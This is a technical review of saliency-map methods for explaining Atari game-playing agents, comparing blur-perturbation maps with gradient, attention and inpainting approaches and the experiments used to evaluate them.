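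Greydanus and colleagues also saved a copy of each network every ten million frames during training, then computed saliency maps for every copy on the same frames, taken from games played by fully trained agents. In Breakout and Space Invaders, the early maps had no clear focus. Half-trained Space Invaders agents seemed to fire upwards without aiming, and their maps highlighted the shield in front of the ship. The focus on targets came later. The maps changed although the frames did not, so they depend on what the network has learned, unlike the output of an edge detector.

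### A ball the agent may remember

The Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a "kill shot" that the opponent could not return. After watching it play, Greydanus and colleagues thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. The saliency maps were evidence against this. As the ball approached, they highlighted the agent's paddle and very little else, not even the ball. After the kill shot, they highlighted only the ball.

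Greydanus and colleagues attribute this to Pong being deterministic. The ball and the opponent always respond the same way to the same moves, so the agent needs little information about them from each frame and can win by repeating a precise series of actions. They took this as evidence that the agent had overfitted to one opponent. In the 2017 version of the paper, they offered determinism only as the probable reason for the dark ball.

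The ball could also score low because the method blurs only the current frame. Before each run on a blurred frame, the re-implementation's code loads the LSTM values saved from normal play, which may already contain the ball's position and speed. If the ball was at heights of 40, 42 and 44 in the last three frames, the network can extrapolate to 46, so blurring the ball in the new frame removes nothing it needs. The ball would then score low even if every move of the paddle depended on it.

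An agent that keeps track of the ball would probably cope with a different opponent, while one that has memorised a series of moves would not, yet both could produce the same map. Blurring the ball in several consecutive frames would help to distinguish them, because the agent's memory would then hold less recent information about the ball.

Their preliminary test of the LSTM partly fits the second explanation, since memory seemed to matter most just before the ball reached the paddle. But the test shrank all the stored values together, so it can't show whether the values that mattered included the ball's position. In Space Invaders, the role of memory was less clear. The gradient maps don't help either, because the notebook computed them with the stored values held fixed.

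Neither explanation accounts for the whole sequence. The ball is as predictable and as easy to remember after the kill shot as it was before, yet the maps highlight it strongly. Greydanus and colleagues point out that neither paddle can alter the outcome by then, which explains why the maps stop highlighting the paddles but not why they highlight the ball.

### Agents that played badly

The A3C agents never surpassed human players in three other games, Ms Pac-Man, Frostbite and Enduro, and Greydanus and colleagues used the maps to look for the reason. In Ms Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts. The maps of several partly trained agents highlighted corridors, but not the ghosts or the player's character. Corridors look different once their dots are gone, so the agents may have been using them to work out where they were.

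The ghosts might also have been dark on the maps because the LSTM kept track of them, but this is unlikely because the agents failed to avoid them. The maps led Greydanus and colleagues to check the game's rewards, and they found that being caught by a ghost gave a reward of zero. The only penalty is losing points the agent could have earned later, and they concluded that this signal was too sparse to learn from.

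In Frostbite, where the player leaps between platforms, the map highlighted the goal at the top of the screen and not the platform where the agent was about to land. In Enduro, it highlighted the distant mountains and not the car ahead. Greydanus and colleagues call the goal and the mountains distractors that prevent the agents from playing well. But they also suggest that the Enduro agent used the mountains to steer, and a good driver might do the same. Without a strong Enduro agent for comparison, the agent's apparent inattention to the car is better evidence of a flaw than its attention to the mountains.

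## The argument for changing one small region at a time

Greydanus and colleagues support their method by briefly arguing that the local blur score approximates a derivative. If so, blur maps and gradient maps both measure the network's sensitivity, but to different changes in the frame.

### A derivative in a chosen direction

Rearranging the blend formula shows what the method adds to a frame. The blended frame for location (i, j) equals Iₜ + d, where

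d = M(i, j) ⊙ (A(Iₜ, σ_A) − Iₜ).

This is the blurred frame minus the original, multiplied by the mask. If d is small, the logits change by about J d, where J is the Jacobian. The actor's score is therefore about

S_π ≈ ½‖J d‖².

A raw gradient map shows the entries of J pixel by pixel. The blur map combines all the entries under one spot into a single score, weighting each by how much the blur brightens or darkens that pixel. Greydanus and colleagues describe this score as a finite-difference estimate of a directional derivative, the rate at which the output changes as the frame moves in one fixed direction. That direction is always toward a copy of the frame with one blurred spot. They did not experimentally test the hypothesis that this restriction is what makes their maps easier to interpret.

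Their method differs from a gradient map in four ways, and any of them could be responsible:

- Locality: each score comes from pixels that lie close together.
- Blur direction: each pixel moves towards the average of its surroundings.
- Finite step: the method measures an actual change in the output, so it can register an object that saturation hides from the gradient. The step can be large, as when the blur almost erases a one-pixel ball, and J d is then only a rough approximation.
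- Pooling: each score adds up the effects of many pixels, positive and negative, before squaring the total.

Locality alone can't explain any advantage the blur map has over a raw gradient map, because each entry in the gradient map already describes a change to a single pixel. The gradient as a whole points in a direction that alters the entire screen, but the map doesn't show the effect of moving the frame that way. Any advantage must therefore come from how the blur changes neighbouring pixels together, or from the size of the step.

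### An example with eight pixels

Suppose an agent has one logit, f = w·x, and a frame consists of two blocks of four pixels. The background block has a uniform brightness of 0.2 and weights of (5, −5, 5, −5). The object block has brightness (0, 1, 1, 0) and weights (0, 1, 1, 0). The background adds nothing to the logit because its weights sum to zero, while the object adds 2. Yet the gradient is 5 in absolute value at every background pixel and at most 1 on the object.

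Replacing each block with its average gives a crude blur. The background doesn't change, so it scores 0. The object becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which lowers its contribution from 2 to 1 and gives it a score of ½ × 1² = 0.5, so the blur map marks only the object.

Since f is linear, the formula ½(w·d)² is exact and the size of the step plays no special part. Other ways of scoring the same blocks help to separate the remaining ingredients:

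| Measure | Background | Object |
|---|---|---|
| Largest absolute gradient | 5 | 1 |
| Average of the absolute gradients | 5 | 0.5 |
| Absolute value of the average gradient | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score after replacing the block with its average | 0 | 0.5 |
| Score after turning the block black | 0 | 2 |
| Score after moving each pixel by 0.1 in whichever direction lowers f | 2 | 0.02 |

The change in the last row is as local as the blur, but it marks the background a hundred times as strongly as the object. Averaging the gradients removes the background without blurring, but only if they keep their signs until after averaging, because averaging absolute values would turn the scattered dots into a bright patch.

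Blurring works well in this example because the background is perfectly flat. If the background had a faint texture of (0.3, 0.1, 0.3, 0.1), averaging the block would lower f by 2, and the background would score four times as much as the object. That score would be correct, since the texture would contribute 2 to the logit. But this suggests that blur maps of Atari games look clean partly because the games have plain backgrounds.

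### What the score misses

Some failures of blur maps follow from the formula alone. For example, uniform areas score zero because d is zero there. Suppose the flat background block has weights of (1, 1, 1, 1). Turning the block black would then lower the logit f by 0.8. A gradient map marks all four pixels, but a blur map leaves them dark.

An agent might well use background colour as a cue. One claim collected in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* is that an agent in a racing game used it to recognise the time of day. A local blur map could provide evidence for or against this claim only near the edges of the coloured area.

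The score also misses redundant cues. Let f = max(a, b), where a and b are the strengths of two cues, both equal to 1. Removing either one leaves f at 1, so both score 0, although removing both would lower f to 0. In Breakout, for example, the missing bricks and the score digits both show how far the game has progressed. If the critic could rely on either, its map might be dark over both. The opposite happens with f = min(a, b), where removing either cue lowers f to 0, so each gets full credit for the same drop.

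*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) explains the problem using Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing a total among contributors. The Shapley value of a region is its average contribution over every order in which the regions could be added to the picture. For max(a, b), whichever cue comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.5. Hiding one patch at a time measures only what that patch adds when all the others are present. LIME's random masks sometimes hide both cues at once, so it can detect them. Testing every combination is infeasible, since the 256 spots on an Atari frame have 2²⁵⁶ possible subsets.

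The score also depends on contrast, because it is roughly the squared directional derivative multiplied by ½‖d‖², and d is larger where the image has more contrast. Suppose the object from the example appears against grey, with brightness (0.5, 1, 1, 0.5). The outer pixels have zero weight, so the object still contributes 2 to the logit. But averaging the block now lowers f by only 0.5, so the score drops from 0.5 to 0.125. A ball could therefore fade from the map as it passes in front of something grey, even if the network's response to it stays the same.

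### Frames the game never draws

Greydanus and colleagues criticised the gradient for leading away from realistic images, but a frame with a blurred spot isn't realistic either. Atrey, Clary and Jensen raise this objection in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*. A game draws each frame from the stored positions of its objects, whereas saliency methods alter the pixels directly, so they may create an image that no arrangement of objects could produce. Atrey and colleagues warn that the network's learned function may not be well defined for such images.

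A network has an output for any set of pixel values. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) accept that altering an image causes the change in output. They object that people expect an explanation to reflect what the network learned from its training data, and the data did not determine its output on altered inputs. That output depends partly on the random starting weights and the designer's choices.

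One example is a network that classifies single words as positive or negative. To explain a decision, a researcher replaces the word with a blank token and compares the two outputs. But the blank token never appeared in training, so no training example helped determine the network's output for it.

The two paddle networks from earlier, with outputs of 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ and 50.5x₁ − 49.5x₂, show how badly this could affect a blur map. Suppose a blur darkens the pixel nearer the paddle's edge, x₁, by 0.3 and its neighbour by 0.2. The first network's output falls by 0.25 and the second's by 5.25. The second network's score is 441 times as high, even though the two networks give the same output on every frame the game can produce. Blurring can cancel opposing gradients, as in the eight-pixel example, but only when it changes the pixels by similar amounts.

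Hase and colleagues propose including altered inputs in training. They tested this on text classifiers by adding a copy of every training text with the same label but at least half of its words removed. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets, while accuracy on texts with missing words rose by up to 22.9 points. An agent could likewise train on frames with blurred spots, so that its responses to them would reflect what it had learned. However, this would produce a different agent, so it can't help explain one that is already trained.

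Experiments on image classifiers show directly that artificial alterations distort the results. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) examined photographs in which LIME had greyed out random regions. The classifier labelled about a fifth of them as jigsaw puzzles, mazes or hen-of-the-wood mushrooms. The score for "dog" may therefore drop because the altered photograph looks like a jigsaw puzzle, regardless of which parts of the dog are missing.

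### Filling the gap with plausible content

One answer to this objection is to replace the region with something that could have been there. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, define the classifier's output without a region r as an average:

p(c | x_∖r) = E[p(c | x_∖r, x_r)].

Here c is the class, x_∖r is the visible part of the image, and the average is over fillings x_r that a generative model produces to fit the visible part. FIDO searches for a small region that preserves the classification when the generative model fills in everything else.

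Chang and colleagues compared different fillings on 50,000 photographs. One test crops each photograph to the area that the map marks, and gives a lower, better score when the crop is small and the classifier still recognises it. The strongest generative model scored −0.02, compared with 0.77 for blurring. In a second test, which used the maps to draw boxes around objects, the same model had an error rate of 57.0 per cent, compared with 51.6 for blurring and 46.9 for a fixed box in the centre of the picture. Chang and colleagues had reasonably not expected compact maps to match the large boxes that people draw, but the benefit of the generative model still depends on the test.

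Agarwal and Nguyen added a generative model to three existing methods, including the sliding grey patch, which reduced the error in locating objects by 0.4 to 3 percentage points. They also replaced the bird in each of 1,000 photographs and checked whether a classifier still recognised it. It did in 26.4 per cent of cases after blurring, 13.3 per cent after greying out, and 8.9 per cent after generative filling. Blurring evidently leaves information behind, at least in large objects. However, random noise gave the lowest rate, 4.4 per cent, even though it is unrealistic, so a low rate doesn't show whether a method removed the bird or confused the classifier.

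Generated content isn't necessarily realistic either. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) measured how far altered photographs were from real ones by comparing the features that a classifier computes from each set. The distance was 30.5 for plain patches of average colour, 56.5 for the older type of generative model that Agarwal and Nguyen used, and 6.7 for a newer model called LaMa.

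When Lindl and colleagues hid three rose hips, LaMa, the better model, redrew them from traces at the edges of the hidden area. If filling a region restores the object, the output barely changes and the object seems unimportant. Enlarging the hidden area by a few pixels solved this in their examples. With a small enlargement, their method beat ordinary LIME on the cropping test, averaging −1.82 against LIME's −1.63 over 100 photographs, but it was slightly less consistent between runs and took about 12 seconds per explanation instead of 4.

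Fillings can also add objects. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (2025) limited its fillings to half of each picture because the model often inserted something new when it filled more. In text, Hase and colleagues found that averaging over generated words was often more than 10 points worse at preserving accuracy than the best simple replacement. The approach has spread despite these results. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) applied it to wildlife research and listed medical studies that replaced lesions with healthy tissue.

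Even a perfect generative model would leave some of the earlier failures in place on an Atari frame. It would fill a gap in a uniform sky with the same colour, so the sky would still score zero. Breakout normally has one ball in play, so if the visible part of the screen contains no ball, the model should draw one in the gap, perhaps a few pixels from the true position. The ball's score would then measure how much its exact position matters, not the effect of removing it.

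In a game, unlike in a photograph, a researcher can also edit the objects themselves. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) did this for an agent in a game with tanks, cities and forts. It removed a tank, for instance, or turned a friend into an enemy, and its maps showed how much the agent's estimates of future reward changed. This method avoids half-erased objects, but it can only reveal whether the agent depends on properties that the researcher thought to alter.

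### An experiment that would isolate locality

To find out which ingredient makes blur maps readable, a researcher could add them to the gradient map one at a time. Let g be the gradient of one logit and b the blurred frame minus the original. Four maps of the same frame would then form a sequence:

1. |g| at each pixel, which is the raw gradient map.
2. |g × b| at each pixel, which adds the blur direction.
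3. |g·d| for each spot, where d = M ⊙ b, which adds pooling over neighbouring pixels.
4. |f(I + d) − f(I)| for each spot, which adds the finite step.

All four would need the same resolution and colour scale. The first three require only one backward pass per logit.

The third map still combines pooling with locality. To separate their effects, the researcher could make another version that pools the same number of pixels from random places on the screen, with the same set of mask weights. Each pixel would get the average score of the groups that include it. If people found this version as readable as the third map, locality would not be the cause of the third map's readability. In the eight-pixel example, the second map already removes the background, because b is zero there. An experiment would be needed to find out whether the same happens with a trained agent.

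No one appears to have published this experiment for a game-playing agent. The closest evidence comes from classifiers, and much of it concerns pooling. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) smoothed two kinds of gradient-based map with a Gaussian filter and found that they often located the right image in a grid of photographs much better. The improvement was largest in networks without batch normalisation, which rescales values inside a network, and one kind of map did not improve at all on a network that had it. The paper suggests that smoothing works by summing the effects of all the pixels in a small window, as the third map does. *Grid Saliency for Context Explanations of Semantic Segmentation* (2019) also averaged its gradient maps over small blocks, partly to make them comparable with coarser perturbation maps.

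Work on the other ingredients is more scattered. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) added up gradients while blurring the entire image in stages, so it used the blur direction without restricting it to one region. *Grad-CAM* (2016) hid squares from 10 to 90 pixels wide and judged 35 pixels the best compromise between sharpness and smoothness. Agarwal and Nguyen also found that maps changed with patch size. A larger patch is less local but also hides more of the picture, so neither comparison isolates the effect of locality.

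SmoothGrad provides some evidence that a readable map doesn't require changing one small region at a time. It adds noise to the whole image at once, and in a random sample of 200 photographs, Smilkov and colleagues found its maps consistently more coherent than raw gradient maps, though they judged this by eye.

For agents, the nearest equivalent is a variant tested by Huber, Limmer and André (2021) in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. It replaces the blur with black discs, which changes the direction of the alteration but keeps it local. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies both SmoothGrad and the local blur method to the same layer of its agents' networks. Those two methods differ in locality, direction and step size, so comparing them could not show which difference mattered.

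## Tests against a planted cue, student judgement and human gaze

For an ordinary Atari agent, nobody knows what a correct saliency map would look like. Researchers can plant a cue in the images so that they know in advance what the network should rely on. They can also compare the maps with where people look when playing the same game, although this measures similarity to human gaze rather than whether the maps show what the agent relies on.

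### Hint pixels at the top of the frame

Greydanus and colleagues planted a cue in Pong, Breakout and Space Invaders. They added a few "hint pixels" at the top of each frame to show which action a strong agent, the expert, rated most probable. Each action had its own position, and only the expert's choice was lit. In a game with six actions, the hint for the third would be 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0.

New agents learned to predict the expert's policy from these frames. The overfit agents received true hints, so they could copy the expert without using the rest of the screen. The control agents received random values in the same pixels and had to use the game itself. Training stopped after 3 million frames, when every agent's average score was at or above human level. The researchers could not tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the blur maps differed clearly between the groups in all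 three games.

The control agents make this a good test because both groups had lit pixels in the same place. An edge detector would have outlined those pixels for both, so the difference between the maps must come from the networks. In the 2017 version of the paper, Greydanus and colleagues called this check on the maps a secondary aim of the experiment and conceded that the example was contrived.

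It was also an easy case for the method. Blurring nearly erases a small bright mark, and the hint contains new information in every frame, so the agent can't rely on memory instead, as it might with the ball in Pong.

The researchers also knew only part of what the maps should show, because the hints were enough to copy the expert but the overfit agents might have used other things too. In some frames the agents' maps marked the ball as well as the hints, perhaps because the agents depended on it a little or because the maps were wrong. Letting the overfit agents play with random hints would have helped to decide which, since an agent that could still return the ball must have been using more than the hints, but the paper reports no such run. It also shows no gradient maps of these agents. A raw gradient map might well have passed the test too, since an output that depends heavily on one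 pixel often has a large derivative there.

### What 31 students concluded

Greydanus and colleagues then surveyed 31 students at Oregon State University. The students watched videos of one overfit and one control agent playing Breakout, answered multiple-choice questions, and then watched the same videos with blur maps and answered again. One question asked which agent had the more robust strategy:

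| Answer | Plain video | Video with maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With 31 students, that is a rise from 11 votes to 18 for the control agent and a fall from 15 to 8 for the overfit agent. The paper doesn't report how many students changed their minds, which affects the strength of the evidence. If exactly seven switched to the control agent and none switched away, a shift that one-sided would happen by chance less than 2 per cent of the time. If ten switched to it and three switched away, the figure would be about 9 per cent.

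The students' comments suggest that the maps caused the change. They generally said they had switched because the overfit agent attended mainly to "the green dots". But everyone saw the plain videos first, so some of the improvement could have come from a second look. A control group that watched the plain videos twice would have controlled for this. The test also used only one pair of agents, and it's fairly easy to guess that an agent relying on odd marks above the playing area is not robust.

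The students also said what visual information they thought each agent primarily used. Without maps, 67.7 per cent named the ball for the overfit agent. With maps, the same share named the hint pixels, the answer the researchers had planted. For the control agent, the share naming the ball fell from 41.9 per cent without maps to 32.3 per cent with them. Greydanus and colleagues suggest this happened because the maps also marked the paddle and the bricks. That may be right, but the researchers hadn't planted an answer for the control agent, so we can't tell whether the maps made the students' beliefs about it more accurate.

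The survey included no gradient maps, so it shows that blur maps can help people but not that they help more than gradient maps. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) did show people gradient maps, but for image classifiers rather than policies. The 54 participants acted as quality testers for a company that sells classifiers. They looked at photographs of dogs, the classifier's predictions and saliency maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the classifier for sale.

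For a classifier that was working properly, the median rating was 4 with raw gradient maps, 4 with SmoothGrad and 3 with Integrated Gradients. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the medians were 2, 2 and 3. The drop was therefore as large with raw gradient maps as with the smoother SmoothGrad maps. Some participants recommended the faulty classifier, even though most said that its maps did not highlight what they expected. Across the whole study, participants relied mainly on the predictions, so the ratings only partly measure how useful the maps were.

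### Planted cues in photographs

Several teams have planted cues in photographs and scored both gradient and perturbation maps against them. None of the experiments in this section used the local blur method, but some used closely related methods.

Adebayo and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs on images where every bird was in front of a sky and every dog was in front of a bamboo forest. When shown only the backgrounds, the network gave the matching label 97 per cent of the time. This confirmed that it had learned the background cue, a kind of check that the hint-pixel experiment lacked.

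They then compared each map with an ideal one that marked only the background, using a measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical images. Raw gradient maps scored 0.62 and LIME 0.59. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by perturbing the input, scored 0.58. A second ideal map gave more weight to the parts of the background that a method marked when no animal was present. Against this map, LIME scored 0.88, raw gradients 0.83 and KernelSHAP 0.78. Neither gradient methods nor perturbation methods were clearly better. Guided Backpropagation scored 0.58 and 0.82, even though its maps hardly change when random weights replace the learned ones, so a good score on this test is weak evidence that a map reflects the network.

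Lin, Lee and Celik (2020), in *What Do You See?*, used smaller cues. They trained 36 image classifiers on data in which some photographs carried a stamp, called a trigger, along with a wrong label, so that the network learned to give that label whenever the trigger appeared. To score a saliency map, they drew a box around its most salient region and divided the area that this box shared with the trigger by the total area the two covered. A perfect match scores 1. For a classifier called VGG-16, with a grey square as the trigger, Lin and colleagues report these scores for the raw gradient and two perturbation methods:

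| Position and width of trigger | Raw gradient | Sliding-patch occlusion | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corner, 20 pixels | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Corner, 40 pixels | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Corner, 60 pixels | 0.27 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Random, 20 pixels | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Random, 40 pixels | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| Random, 60 pixels | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

LIME beat the raw gradient each time the trigger was in the corner and lost each time it was in a random position. Occlusion beat the raw gradient only for the two larger corner triggers. Across all their networks, Lin and colleagues conclude that only one of the seven methods they tried, a perturbation method, could uncover the entire trigger. But the VGG-16 results don't show a general advantage for either family. The scoring also penalizes scattered maps, because the box has to enclose every edge that remains after smoothing, so a single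 stray patch far from the trigger can make it much too large.

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) report the result most favourable to perturbation in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They planted patches 64 pixels wide, such as a smiling face or a strawberry, in photographs 224 pixels wide, and softened the edges so that the network would not just learn to detect sharp borders. They made maps with 16 methods from both families and measured how well each map correlated with the area of the patch. Most methods struggled to beat an edge detector, and only occlusion did so consistently.

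Casper and colleagues' test was generous to the methods because every photograph contained the trigger. But it favoured occlusion in particular, because the target was a solid block and occlusion produces solid blocks. If a network recognised the smiling face by its eyes and mouth, a map marking only those features would correlate poorly with the whole patch, even though it would show more precisely what the network uses.

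No method can mark a cue that is missing from the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* gives an example with a classifier for sheep and cows. Its training photographs of sheep often contained a red patch, and it mistook a sheep without the patch for a cow. A Grad-CAM map of that photograph could not reveal the cause, because there was no patch to highlight. Mapping the training images that had most influenced the decision did reveal it. Similarly, an overfit Atari agent's play might collapse if its hints disappeared, and neither a blur map nor a gradient map of the new frames could show what was missing.

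### Where people look

Tests with planted cues provide little evidence about how agents play unaltered games. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, used human gaze as a reference instead. They trained agents with the reinforcement learning algorithm PPO on Breakout, Freeway, Frostbite, Ms Pac-Man, Montezuma's Revenge and Seaquest, and made blur maps of the agents.

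The gaze data came from Atari-HEAD, a collection of eye-tracking recordings. Its players advanced the game almost frame by frame, because at full speed their eye movements were rushed and inaccurate. Agents get into situations that good players avoid, so many of the frames Guo and colleagues wanted to study had no recorded gaze. They trained a network on the recordings to predict where a person would look. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.562 with real gaze on recordings held out of training. They then compared the blur maps with these predictions on 100 frames per game.

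They used two measures. The first was the correlation between the two maps, which counts it as an error when the agent's map marks something people ignore, and equally when it misses something they look at. The second was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is approximately

Σ Q log(Q/P),

where Q is the share of human gaze at each location and P is the share of the agent's map. Lower values mean closer agreement. Because Q multiplies each term, the measure mainly penalises the agent's map for missing places where people look. Suppose a person's gaze is split equally between two of four regions. A map spread evenly over all four regions has a divergence of 0.69. A map that marks only one of the two gets about 17 with the small constant that Guo and colleagues added to avoid dividing by zero.

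The average correlation with predicted gaze was 0.170 before training and 0.320 after, so more than half of the final agreement was present before the networks had learned anything about the games. Guo and colleagues attribute this to untrained networks already responding to conspicuous image features. The blur method probably also contributes, because it leaves plain backgrounds dark for any network, and people tend to look at objects and edges.

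The increase from 0.170 to 0.320 can't come from the images, because the frames were the same. The agents' maps also matched human gaze better than they matched two simpler models, one based on motion and the other on colour, brightness and orientation. During training, agreement with gaze rose along with the game score, with an average correlation of 0.813. Any two things that improve steadily during training will be correlated, so comparing agents trained by different algorithms gives better evidence. In that comparison, the correlation between score and agreement with gaze averaged 0.631 across five games.

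Guo and colleagues left out gradient maps on the grounds that such maps often highlight regions with no relevant objects. This is reasonable in a study of agents, but it means their results can't show that blur maps agree with gaze better than gradient maps do.

### Why agreement with gaze does not make a map faithful

Agreement with human gaze is evidence that a saliency map is readable. It can't show whether the map is faithful to the agent's network, because gaze recordings contain no information about that network. For example, suppose the gaze-prediction network's own output were used as the saliency map for every agent. It would match the reference perfectly and be easy to read, because it would mark the things people look at. But like an edge detector's output, it would be the same for every agent, so it could not be faithful to them all.

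A more faithful map can also agree less with human gaze. If an agent has overfit to the hint pixels, a faithful map would highlight them, while a person playing Breakout would watch the ball.

Guo and colleagues found something similar when they varied the discount factor, γ. A reward 100 steps away keeps 99 per cent of its value when γ is 0.9999, but almost none when γ is 0.9. In Breakout, the maps of agents trained with 0.9 mostly marked the ball. With 0.9999, they marked the number of lives left, which people rarely look at. Overall, the maps agreed best with human gaze at 0.9, but those at 0.9999 may have been equally faithful to agents that depended on the lives display.

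People can also use information without looking at it. A player who remembers how many lives are left does not need to check the display, so the display may matter even to a player who is not looking at it. Guo and colleagues included the divergence for this reason, as it penalises maps only lightly for marking extra things.

Guo and colleagues also used gaze to diagnose mistakes. They collected 100 frames per game from just before an agent lost a life. In Montezuma's Revenge, the maps agreed with gaze less than usual in these frames, from which they inferred that the agents had failed to pick out the relevant objects. In Ms Pac-Man and Seaquest, the maps agreed with gaze more than usual. One Ms Pac-Man agent ran into a ghost that its map had highlighted, which they interpreted as good perception followed by a bad decision.

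This diagnosis assumes that the maps are faithful. A blur map highlights a ghost if blurring it changes the network's output, but that change may have nothing to do with recognising danger. The network might even have learned to approach the ghost. Guo and colleagues themselves recommend using the maps to form hypotheses, then testing them by changing the state of the game.

### Attention built into the agent

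An agent with an attention mechanism assigns weights to different parts of the frame as it runs, and these weights form a map. In *Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents*, Nikulin, Ianina and colleagues (2019) compared the attention maps of five such designs with human gaze recorded in Atari-HEAD. They used five games, with five trained agents for each design on each game.

One measure used by Nikulin and colleagues rescales each map to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the points where people looked, so chance would give 0. No design consistently scored best. The design that produced the crispest maps had the highest average in Breakout (1.385) but fell below chance in Ms Pac-Man (−0.136) and Space Invaders (−0.230). Nikulin and colleagues considered its maps the easiest to interpret. Crispness and agreement with gaze both seem to be signs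 of readability, but a map can be crisp without matching where people look.

Agreement with gaze did not rise with skill here either. In Breakout, the design with the highest average score of the five, 624 points, had the lowest agreement with gaze, at 0.510. Another scored 601 points with an agreement of 1.344. The experiment did not score blur maps or gradient maps, so it is evidence about gaze as a measure, but not about which of the two methods is better.

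*Towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning Using Attention Augmented Agents* (Mott, Zoran and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that uses attention as a bottleneck. The agent divides the frame's features into a 27 by 20 grid. Each of four attention heads assigns the cells weights that add up to 1 and passes on only the weighted sum, so a cell with a weight of zero in every head contributes nothing to the next action. This is a reason to think the attention map is faithful to the agent's decision, and human gaze can't provide one.

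Mott and colleagues checked that claim by setting every weight below a tenth of the head's maximum to zero and letting the agent keep playing. Its performance did not get worse in the four games they tried, so the faint parts of the maps seem to matter little. They also pasted an extra fish into Seaquest frames, entering from the left at the start of an episode, which never happened in training. The attention map marked the fish, and the agent moved towards it and fired. The shot had no effect because the fish existed only in the image, and the agent turned back and fired again.

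They then applied the local blur method to the same kind of agent in Ms Pac-Man. They measured changes in the action probabilities rather than the logits, which can shift together without affecting the policy. The blur map for the policy matched one attention head that marked the area around Pac-Man, and the map for the value estimate matched another that marked paths further ahead.

This agreement is better evidence of faithfulness than agreement with gaze, because both maps come from the same network and the researchers obtained them in different ways. But they judged the match by eye and gave no score. The attention map is also an imperfect reference. Each cell combines information from a wider area of the screen and from earlier frames, so a high weight doesn't identify particular pixels. Later layers may also ignore some of what an attention head passes on.

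For an ordinary agent without attention, the blur-based policy map also centred on the area around Pac-Man but was less sharp, and the value map mostly marked the score. A player planning a route through the maze would have little reason to look at the score, but it may still help predict how many points remain to be won.

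## Modified gradient maps on Breakout and Seaquest

Researchers can get a readable map from the gradient by changing the rules of the backward pass. This takes far less computation than blurring, and the network never processes an altered frame. Guided Backpropagation and Grad-CAM are two well-known methods of this kind, and both can produce clear maps for Atari agents. Researchers disagree about whether these maps still describe the agent.

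### How the two repairs work

A backward pass works from the output down through the layers. At each rectifier it computes a gradient R, the rate at which the output changes with that rectifier's value. An ordinary backward pass sets R to zero if the rectifier is inactive, because a tiny change to its input then has no effect. Guided Backpropagation also sets R to zero if R is negative. As *Automatic Photo Orientation Detection with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) explains, this leaves only pixels that give positive evidence all the way up the network, so many more pixels on the map are zero.

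Suppose a logit is f = h₁ − h₂, where h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the pixel values are x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1. Both rectifiers are active, so f equals 2x₂ near this image and the true gradient is (0, 2). Guided Backpropagation drops h₂, whose gradient is −1, and gives (1, 1), which marks both pixels equally although x₁ has no influence on f here. If the weight on h₂ were −5, the true gradient would be (−4, 6), but the guided map would still be (1, 1).

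Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a convolutional layer, usually the last. Let Aᵏ be the grid of responses from filter k in that layer, Z the number of cells in the grid, and y the output to explain. The method computes a weight for each filter and then a map L:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ

L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ)

For example, suppose one filter has a response of 4 at the ball and a weight of 0.5, and another has a response of 2 at the paddle and a weight of −1. The sums are 2 at the ball and −2 at the paddle, so the map marks the ball and leaves the paddle dark. The last step enlarges the grid to the size of the frame. On the 7 by 7 grid of a typical Atari network, each cell covers an area about 12 pixels wide, which is too coarse to locate the ball precisely.

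### Six methods on four agents

*Are Gradient-based Saliency Maps Useful in Deep Reinforcement Learning?* (Rosynski, Kirchner and Valdenegro-Toro, 2020) tested these modifications on four kinds of agent. An A3C agent and a Q-network with separate value and advantage streams played both Breakout and Seaquest. Two others played only Seaquest: an A3C agent with an LSTM, and a two-stream Q-network with attention and a recurrent layer. The Q-network with attention was the strongest, with 9,521 points.

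The researchers laid the maps over videos of the games and judged them by eye. They called a highlight stable if it appeared in most frames, and unstable if it appeared only in every fourth or fifth frame or less often. They had developed two of the six methods themselves, G1Grad-CAM and G2Grad-CAM.

| Method | Construction | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | No change | Very noisy, poorly suited to debugging |
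| Guided Backpropagation | Drops negative gradients at rectifiers | Best and most stable overall |
| Grad-CAM | Weights and adds filter responses | Stable but often inverted; better for poorly trained agents |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM times Guided Backpropagation | Very unstable |
| G1Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM with negative gradients dropped | Very clear for one Breakout agent, poor for the same kind of agent in Seaquest |
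| G2Grad-CAM | G1Grad-CAM times Guided Backpropagation | Very unstable |

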